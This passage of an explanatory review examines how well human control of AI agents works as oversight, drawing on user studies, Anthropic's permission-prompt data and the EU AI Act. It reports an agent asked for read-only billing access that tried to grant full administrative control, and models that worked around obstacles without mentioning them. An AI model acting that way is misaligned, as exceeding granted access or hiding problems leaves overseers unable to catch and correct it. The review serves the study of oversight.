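All three kinds of help reduced workload significantly, and autonomy reduced it most. Commands also gave people a significantly better experience than playing alone. Discussion scored higher on experience than solo play, but not significantly (*p* = 0.12). Commands and discussion didn't differ significantly on either measure.

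Discussion spared players some planning but required them to talk more. The companion took three to five seconds to reply in a discussion, compared with one to three seconds for a command. "I could have finished the game if there was no discussion," one player said. A faster model would help. A harder puzzle might also make discussion more useful, since several players found this one easy enough to solve without advice.

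In the autonomous mode, players lost control of their partner and also had nothing left to do themselves, so its score of 2.61 can't be attributed to the loss of control alone. One player said, "I don't know what I should do in this mode." Several of the eleven ratings, such as those for challenge and mastery, are bound to be low for someone who is only watching. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the four modes differed in several ways at once.

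A fairer test would include a companion that decides for itself to move three of the stones and leaves the other two to the player. The considerate partners in Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game suggest that people might like such a companion. The study also gives no measure of how well people did in any mode, so it can't show whether control helped the team. The researchers could report how long each pair took to open the door.

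Some players felt that the companion they commanded was "more like a tool than a part of the game". One praised it as "a good soldier". Others wanted it to have a backstory and facial expressions.

Whether players prefer commands or discussion may depend on why they play. Among nine players who cared mainly about completing tasks, five preferred commands and three preferred discussion. Among eight who played for the story, one preferred commands and five preferred discussion. This is weak evidence because the groups are tiny and the researchers sorted people into them after the experiment.

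### Automation that makes mistakes

*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared a fully automatic assistant with a guided one that left much for people to do themselves. Twenty people used both assistants in Google Sheets and in Figma. The automatic assistant tried to complete a whole task from a typed request. The guided one gave illustrated instructions and offered to do the repetitive steps. Before it did those steps, people could correct the details it had taken from their request.

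| | Guided assistant | Automatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Sheets task completed | 88.5% | 35% |
| Share of the Figma task completed | 55% | 20% |
| Trial-and-error attempts, all participants | 89 | 192 |

Eighteen of the 20 people in Sheets and 16 in Figma also felt more in control with the guided assistant. Performance rose along with their sense of control.

The automatic assistant was a weak baseline, however. The researchers designed it to make the sort of mistakes that commercial assistants made at the time. For example, when asked to colour the values above 40 in one column, it might colour the whole sheet. No participant fully completed a task with it, and one called full automation "a bit of a gamble".

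The guided assistant's illustrated instructions may also have helped people, apart from any effect of having more control. Khurana and colleagues give good evidence that people do better when they can steer an unreliable assistant, but the result may not hold for an agent that usually gets the task right. Even with this assistant, six of the 20 participants preferred full automation. Most of those six were computer science professionals who were happy to fix a rough draft.

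### Approving a plan

People can also approve a whole plan before the AI starts work, instead of approving each action. Many coding agents have a "plan mode" that works like this. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built one for an AI agent in Excel.

In Plan Mode, the agent first asks about anything unclear. It then lists up to seven steps, which the person can rewrite, reorder or delete. The agent can't change the workbook until the person clicks a button to run the plan, and they can run only the first few steps if they choose. In Act Mode, the same agent starts editing immediately. Both versions ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

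Twenty-four spreadsheet users did one task in each mode. Half created a budget and a schedule, and the other half used data to choose a holiday and a film.

| | Plan Mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Messages from the person | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Messages spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Approximate text the AI generated, in tokens | 11,000 | 17,000 |
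| People very satisfied with their spreadsheet | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

People preferred Plan Mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, including how well they could steer the agent, but they hardly used its controls. Two people edited the plan directly and six ran only part of it. Fourteen didn't change the agent's first plan at all, even by asking in the chat. Still, 14 people spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the steps.

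Kumar and colleagues call this "control without action" and argue that controls can be valuable even if people don't use them. This fits with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people were much more willing to use a forecasting model if they could adjust it even slightly. Someone who reads a plan, likes it and clicks "execute" has made a decision, so an unedited plan doesn't mean the person had no influence.

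But the questions may have mattered more than the plan. People answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 44% of the requirements they gave in Plan Mode came from those answers. They might have been just as happy with an agent that asked its questions and then started work without a plan to approve. An experiment could test this by comparing four versions of the agent, with and without questions and with and without a plan to approve.

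Unlike the people working beside the office robot, the spreadsheet users were free to answer questions, because the agent waited for them. Even so, the nine people who wrote the most detailed first requests enjoyed Act Mode more. One found it "more natural and freestyle".

The tutorial may also have tilted the preferences. It demonstrated Plan Mode's special controls, while Act Mode had none to demonstrate, so participants could probably guess which version was new. (The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel.)

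The evidence that the two modes produced similar spreadsheets is weaker than the evidence for the preference. The researchers counted the spreadsheets' contents but didn't judge their quality. With 24 people and four tasks, the comparison for each task rests on about six spreadsheets per mode. Some counts also differed. The typical budget had 10.5 tables in Act Mode and 4.5 in Plan Mode, though more tables don't necessarily make a better budget.

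#### Seeing a plan and changing it

Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, tried to separate the benefit of seeing a plan from the benefit of editing it. Thirty-five people typed instructions for a pair of robot arms, which had to set a table, prepare a snack or clear up. GPT-5.1 turned the instructions into a plan. People could watch a simulation of the plan, revise it, and then run it on the real robot. Each person did the same job with three versions of the system:

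- **Editable plan:** People could inspect every step, change the order and adjust details such as where the robot put a cup.
- **Visible plan:** People saw the main steps but couldn't edit them directly.
- **No plan:** People saw only what the robot did in the simulation.

They could revise their typed instructions in all three.

People felt more in control with an editable plan than with no plan (an average of 3.50 compared with 3.15, *p* = 0.007), and they also found the robot easier to understand. Workload was significantly higher with the editable plan than with the visible one (37.86 compared with 29.92). Usability did not differ significantly, and neither did how many of the job's three parts the robot completed.

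Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need to be able to both see and edit a plan. However, felt control didn't differ significantly between the plan people could edit and the one they could only see, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of editing. The study therefore shows that being able to both see and edit a plan can help, but not how much editing adds. Paleja and colleagues' ratings don't show this either.

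The extra work was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest of the three jobs. One person who did that job said the editing "seemed unnecessary" because the robot already had the positions right. Editing may be more worth the effort for harder jobs.

This study also shows the limits of instructions in ordinary language. "Move the object left" doesn't specify how far to move it, or whose left. One participant found it much easier to enter a position than to describe it. Six people complained that similar instructions led to different plans, so they couldn't rely on wording that had worked before. Yet one person who had the more precise controls still typed "Move the bowl to the left 3 inches."

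### Knowing when to step in

Someone who runs several agents at once can't discuss every step with each of them, and may not notice when one gets stuck. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a tool to help software developers in this position. It divides a project into tasks, identifies which depend on each other, and logs what each agent does. A dashboard shows which agents have finished, hit an error, got stuck or asked a question.

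Sixteen developers worked on two small projects with six tasks each, one with the tool and one without. They had 20 minutes per project and could run as many agents as they liked. The ratings in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
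| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 | Yes |

Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with the tool, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their current setup. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or think they were significantly better at correcting the agents.

The tool could still have raised felt control by a whole point without this study detecting it. The 95% confidence interval for the change, calculated from the published *p*-value, runs from about −0.6 to 1.3 points. But any improvement was almost certainly smaller than the 2.56-point gain in noticing when agents needed attention.

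The tool made it easier for developers to see that an agent had stopped, but not to work out what to tell it. The dashboard also doesn't show when a busy agent is doing the wrong thing. Developers have to read the code to catch that, and the tool may have made some of them less inclined to do so. One said they were "less likely to ask follow-up questions" or inspect the work closely. Others said tracking the agents by hand had helped them remember what each one was doing.

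The gain in speed also doesn't show that the code was better. Long and colleagues checked that the code contained the changes developers reported, but nobody had to review it, and the researchers didn't measure how well people could spot errors. We can't tell how much of the gain came from the dashboard and how much from better planning. Six of the eight people who used the tool first said they later applied its planning ideas without it, which would have made the tool's advantage look smaller than it was.

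### When the AI chooses the controls

An AI can also use a person's request to decide which controls to offer. Amin, Dutoit and colleagues (2026), in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing*, built an image editor that does this. If someone asks for a "more dramatic" picture, the AI picks sliders that seem relevant, such as contrast and exposure, and suggests starting values. The AI can apply the sliders to the whole picture or to one object. The person can move or reject them and still use the ordinary controls.

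Twelve people with intermediate or professional experience edited one photo with this version and another without the AI's sliders. Eleven preferred having the sliders, and the twelfth liked both versions equally. Yet participants reported feeling significantly less in control with the sliders (*p* = 0.046). When asked to compare the versions directly, six felt more in control without the sliders, three with them, and three saw no difference.

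With the AI's sliders, people made about 26 adjustments per minute themselves, compared with 11 without them. On average, they accepted only about a third of the AI's proposals unchanged. They felt less in control with the sliders, even though they were doing more by hand.

Amin and colleagues explain this by distinguishing control over execution from control over framing. People could move any slider, but the AI had already chosen which sliders to show and where to set them, with little explanation. One participant "got a little hooked" on its suggestions. Another said he was more likely to accept a suggestion that fitted the project, even if he wouldn't have thought of it himself.

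Users didn't create the kitchen's settings either, but the same two appeared every round, so people could learn what each one did. In the image editor, the controls depended on the picture and the request.

The drop in felt control could easily be a chance result, because its *p*-value is only just below the usual threshold and it was one of well over a dozen comparisons. The preference is much clearer. People spent about 17 minutes on each photo in both conditions, and the researchers didn't assess the quality of the finished images.

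### Felt control, preference and performance

The table compares the first version named in each row with the second.

| Study | Comparison | Felt control | Preference | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Spoken commands or command wheel | Not measured | Spoken commands | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Commands or discussion, or full autonomy | Higher | 21 of 24 chose commands or discussion, none chose autonomy | Not reported |
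| Khurana and colleagues | Guided or automatic assistant | Higher | Mostly guided | Better |
| Kumar and colleagues | Plan first or act immediately | Better able to steer | Mostly plan first | Similar content, quality not judged |
| Schroder and colleagues | Editable plan or no plan | Higher | No overall count | No significant difference |
| Long and colleagues | Monitoring tool or none | No significant difference | 14 of 16 chose the tool | More tasks completed, quality not judged |
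| Amin and colleagues | AI's sliders or ordinary controls only | Lower | 11 of 12 chose the AI's sliders | Similar time, quality not judged |

The last two rows show the clearest gap between preference and felt control. The monitoring tool spared developers a lot of bookkeeping, and the AI's sliders spared image editors from searching through menus. People seem willing to accept a tool that gives them no more control, or even a little less, if it makes their work easier or more enjoyable. An experimenter who asks only which version people prefer could therefore mistake convenience for a sense of control.

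Felt control and performance did not always rise together. The editable robot plans made people feel more in control but did not detectably improve task success. The monitoring tool raised output, with no detectable gain in felt control. Both clearly rose only in Khurana and colleagues' study, where the alternative was an assistant that often got the task wrong.

Some of the missing differences in performance may be real ones that the studies were too small to detect. When *n* people each try two versions, the study has 80% power only for an average difference of about

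2.8 / √*n*

standard deviations of the difference between each person's two results. For the 35 people with the robot arms, that is about 0.5 standard deviations, and a little more after correcting for three comparisons. Editable plans could have improved task success by less than that and the study would probably have missed it.

The study of 12 image editors could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. If people's times with the two versions had a correlation of 0.5, that is about six minutes, which is a lot for a 17-minute job. The spreadsheet comparisons, with about six workbooks per mode for each task, could reveal only very large differences. The coding and guided-assistant studies were just as small, but they found differences in performance because those differences were huge.

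## What the results say about human oversight

"Human control" can mean adjusting a willing partner to your preferences, as people did when they told the AI's cook to leave the serving to them. It can also mean catching and correcting a partner that is acting wrongly, which is what oversight requires. Most of the experiments so far tested the first kind. The cook in McDonald and Gonzalez's kitchen never did anything dangerous, and people couldn't stop it during a round, so we can learn very little about oversight from its ratings.

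*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) similarly distinguishes negative control, where a person steps in to correct a system that has gone wrong, from positive control, where the person contributes to what the system does throughout. A product can offer a lot of one kind of control and very little of the other.

### The steps of oversight

To prevent harm, someone has to notice what the AI is doing, judge that it is wrong and intervene. The AI then has to obey, and all of this has to happen in time. The chance that oversight works is therefore

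P(notice) × P(judge) × P(intervene) × P(obey) × P(in time)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Even if every step succeeds 90% of the time, the result is only about 59%. A better stop button also can't do much for someone who notices one problem in ten.

| Step | Experiments that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Long and colleagues' dashboard helped developers see which agents had stopped or needed help. | Whether people notice an agent that is busy doing the wrong thing |
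| Judge | Fischer and colleagues' clinicians tended to let go of the button when the AI steered into the wrong artery. | Whether people can spot mistakes that don't show up on a screen |
| Intervene | People working beside the office robot left most of its questions unanswered. | Whether they would have responded to something more urgent |
| Obey | Schermerhorn and Scheutz's space robot refused some orders, and students didn't mind. | How people react when a refusal does harm |
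| In time | When the AI pushed the wire, clinicians couldn't stop it before a fork. | How much warning people need in other tasks |

The wire experiment is the only one that covers every step, and it gives the best evidence that human control can make up for an AI that performs poorly. The AI reached the target in 23% of runs on its own and in 97% when a person could take back control by releasing a button. But most of the participants were experts, and they had only one AI to watch and could do the job without it.

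They also had good reason to pay attention, because the AI usually failed. The National Academies committee describes an "automation conundrum": the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely people are to know what is going on when they have to take over. People are especially likely to miss rare and unexpected events. An AI that fails once in a thousand runs may therefore be harder to oversee than one that fails three times in four, though it needs overseeing less often.

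Judging takes knowledge of the work as well as attention. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), researchers analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with an expert user still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with a novice. (An AI model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and it partly recognised experts by their corrections, so the link may look stronger than it is.)

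### From liking control to preventing harm

Someone who wants to use the kitchen results as evidence about safety needs an argument like this:

1. People like having control over an AI partner.
2. People use the controls they like.
3. When people use these controls, they prevent harm.

There is good evidence that people like having control over an AI teammate, but how much they want depends on what the AI is about to do. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can send messages and change files. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for drafting and sending an email to a professor, but between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks.

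The lowest of these ratings was for checking that an assignment was ready to submit, which the researchers considered the job with the highest stakes. In that job, the agent only identified the right file, and students could check its answer before acting on it, whereas the email had already been sent. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people want approval when an action is irreversible and other people will see it, though they acknowledge that the two jobs differed in other ways.

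People don't always use a control they like. Most of Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet users, for example, liked being able to edit their agent's first plan but left it unchanged. The same happens on a larger scale in Claude Code, whose manual mode asks for permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

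People may also give up direct control without switching anything off. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to write advertisements with either another person or an AI agent that could edit the same text and images. People with an AI partner delegated 17% more of the work and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. Their teams produced 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text but worse images. Only the person could submit an advertisement, so people kept the final say, but they may not have checked the work before submitting it.

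People mostly decide what to do and leave the AI to decide how. In the Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Decisions about how to carry out a plan can easily cause harm. Anthropic reports an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to grant full administrative control. The person's plan was harmless, so approving it beforehand would not have prevented the problem.

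#### Does using the control prevent harm?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Perfect reviewers would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were safe, so this figure doesn't show that users are careless. To judge that, we need to know how they respond to dangerous commands.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work without knowing which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

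The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code to lose, so people may be more careful in real projects. The fall during a session could also partly reflect which testers got that far, since people who click through prompts quickly see more of them. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

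Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But someone may reject a plan just to shape the work, for example because they want a different feature. The rejection rate therefore doesn't measure how many harmful plans users would catch.

The best supported of the three premises is therefore that people like having control. People use the controls they like in some cases but not in others, and whether using them prevents harm depends on the control. In the best evidence, clinicians with a button rescued most runs, while testers reading prompts missed most dangerous commands.

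### The best case for the argument

The argument has some support. In the kitchen, people lowered a partner's rating more when it ignored settings they had chosen themselves. If customers do the same, companies have a commercial reason to make their products obey. But people can punish only the disobedience they notice, so this pressure might produce an AI that obeys where people can see and is careless elsewhere.

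Control may also keep people engaged. Tsamados and colleagues cite research in which more automation reduced people's sense of control, and with it how closely they monitored the results of their actions. The National Academies committee describes studies in which periods of manual work improved people's engagement and helped them keep their skills. It also cites a review that found people generally performed better and had less workload when they, rather than the system, set the level of automation, although few studies have compared the two.

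The kitchen's settings require less of people than either of these. They are closer to "playbook" control, which the committee warns could make people less aware of what is happening and less likely to realize they should step in.

Data from Claude Code offer some hope that experience changes how people supervise. New users let the agent act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to a 2026 Blockchain News report on an Anthropic study. But experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble. We don't know how many interruptions caught a real problem, or how many problems passed without an interruption.

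An experimenter could test the engagement argument by introducing a fault partway through a late round, making the AI's cook carry finished soups away from the serving area. All participants would have the same stop button, but only half would have chosen the cook's settings. The researchers would count how many people pressed the button, how soon they pressed it, and how often they pressed it when nothing was wrong. They would need to count these false alarms because someone who stopped the cook every ten seconds would catch every fault, but the team would serve few soups.

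### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on oversight for "high-risk" systems, and none of them concerns whether users enjoy having control. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

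- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements follow the steps of oversight fairly closely. Monitoring corresponds to noticing, interpretation to judging, and the last two items to intervening and being obeyed. The requirement for a safe state matters because stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's database could be worse than letting it finish. Article 14 doesn't set a time limit for the system to respond.

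The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 without changing its text. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as remote biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is a regulated product or part of one. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Systems already on the market that are intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

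The point about automation bias is the weakest of the five, because being aware of a tendency doesn't necessarily stop it. If testers reject fewer dangerous commands as the prompts increase, the obvious remedy is fewer prompts. A 2025 legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

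For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If two reviewers each caught 13.6% of errors independently, together they would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²), but the second would add much less if both tended to miss the same errors.

### From supervision to teaming

Tsamados and colleagues think supervision is the wrong model for controlling today's AI. In the traditional account, a supervisor plans the task, programs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Choosing the kitchen's settings is mainly planning and programming, whereas oversight depends on monitoring and intervening.

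Supervisors with little to do lose track of the system and their skills fade, so they intervene badly when something goes wrong. Organisations may respond by automating even more. One of the paper's examples is the US Patriot missile system, which has fired on friendly forces. An Army investigation found that its operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking.

Tsamados and colleagues argue that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents, make this worse. They work too fast for a person to follow and can do too many things for anyone to list the right interventions in advance. Their behaviour also varies, so it is hard to know what abnormal behaviour would look like. The alternative is to treat control as something the person and the AI produce together, which has four requirements:

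- a shared understanding of the task, each member's role and each member's limits
- good communication, including warnings when something has gone wrong
- commitment, meaning that a member can lock in a behaviour so that others can rely on it
- conventions that the team builds up by working together.

The kitchen's visible settings are a small example of commitment. If a cook that is supposed to avoid the plates picks one up, the person has a reason to look more closely. In Johnson and colleagues' blocks game, the agent and the student sometimes fetched the same colour when they did not communicate.

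The case for teaming as a means of control is still mostly theoretical. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that research on human-machine teams has focused on performance rather than control, and has mostly taken place in short laboratory simulations. Almost all the experiments described here share those limits. Teaming also doesn't remove the need to catch mistakes, because it relies on the AI to report its own problems and works badly when the AI doesn't report them.

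### Why a satisfied user is weak evidence

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, more often failed to mention obstacles to their work. For example, an agent might be unable to find the file it was supposed to use and work around the problem without mentioning it. The person may still be very pleased with the result.

An agent can respect its limits and still fail to report what went wrong. OpenAI had found the earlier GPT-6 Astra better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but reporting problems is a separate skill, and a company needs to test both.

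An invented example shows how much unreported problems weaken the evidence from satisfaction. Suppose an agent follows its instructions in 80% of tasks, and users are satisfied with 95% of those. When it doesn't follow them, it says so, and users are satisfied only 20% of the time. The chance that a satisfied user's instructions were followed is then

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20) = 95%

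If the agent stops mentioning its failures and users are satisfied with 80% of the failed tasks, the chance that a task succeeded when the user was satisfied falls to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.16) = 83%. That is hardly better than the 80% we would have assumed without the ratings. Yet overall satisfaction rises from 80% to 92%, so a company that looked only at ratings would think the agent had improved.

The students were told to have the agent draft and send an email, and it did. All 20 still named the lack of a confirmation step as a concern, including one who had told the agent to send the email but thought it should have waited for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when people accept that the agent did the work competently but wish it hadn't acted without asking. The email also had the lowest average rating for success, 3.70 out of 5, so some of the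 discomfort may have been about the work itself.

### A checklist for "keeps humans in control"

Suppose a company sells a coding agent with permission prompts like those in Claude Code's manual mode, and advertises that the agent "keeps humans in control". The table applies seven questions to that claim, using Anthropic's data.

| Question | Answer for permission prompts |
|---|---|
| Does the control let people shape the AI, or catch its mistakes? | It is meant to catch mistakes. |
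| Can people see the problem before it does harm? | They see each command before it runs, unless they have switched the prompts off. Prompts don't reveal work that the agent skipped. |
| Can people tell that something is wrong? | Usually not, in the test: 13.6% rejected a clearly dangerous command. |
| Do people keep using the control? | Many don't. A quarter of sessions start without prompts. |
| Does the AI obey in time? | A rejected command doesn't run. A buyer should also test whether the agent then tries to do the same thing another way. |
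| Is it better than the alternatives? | Not in this test, where the automated check blocked 89%. |
| Who measured this, and how? | Anthropic, which was making the automated check its default, used paid testers in an artificial environment. |

The company could truthfully say that users can approve every command. Its broader claim would need evidence that users reject the dangerous ones, which a customer satisfaction survey wouldn't provide.

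Having a person review everything alongside the automated check would have improved detection only slightly in the test. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those (5%), so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were less likely to catch a command that the check had missed than a dangerous command in general, so the two didn't fail independently.

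That calculation applies to people who review a long stream of mostly harmless commands. They might do much better if the agent asked them only about the few that matter. Anthropic doesn't say how often the automated check blocked safe commands in this test. A buyer would want to know that too, because a check that blocked everything would catch every attack. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.
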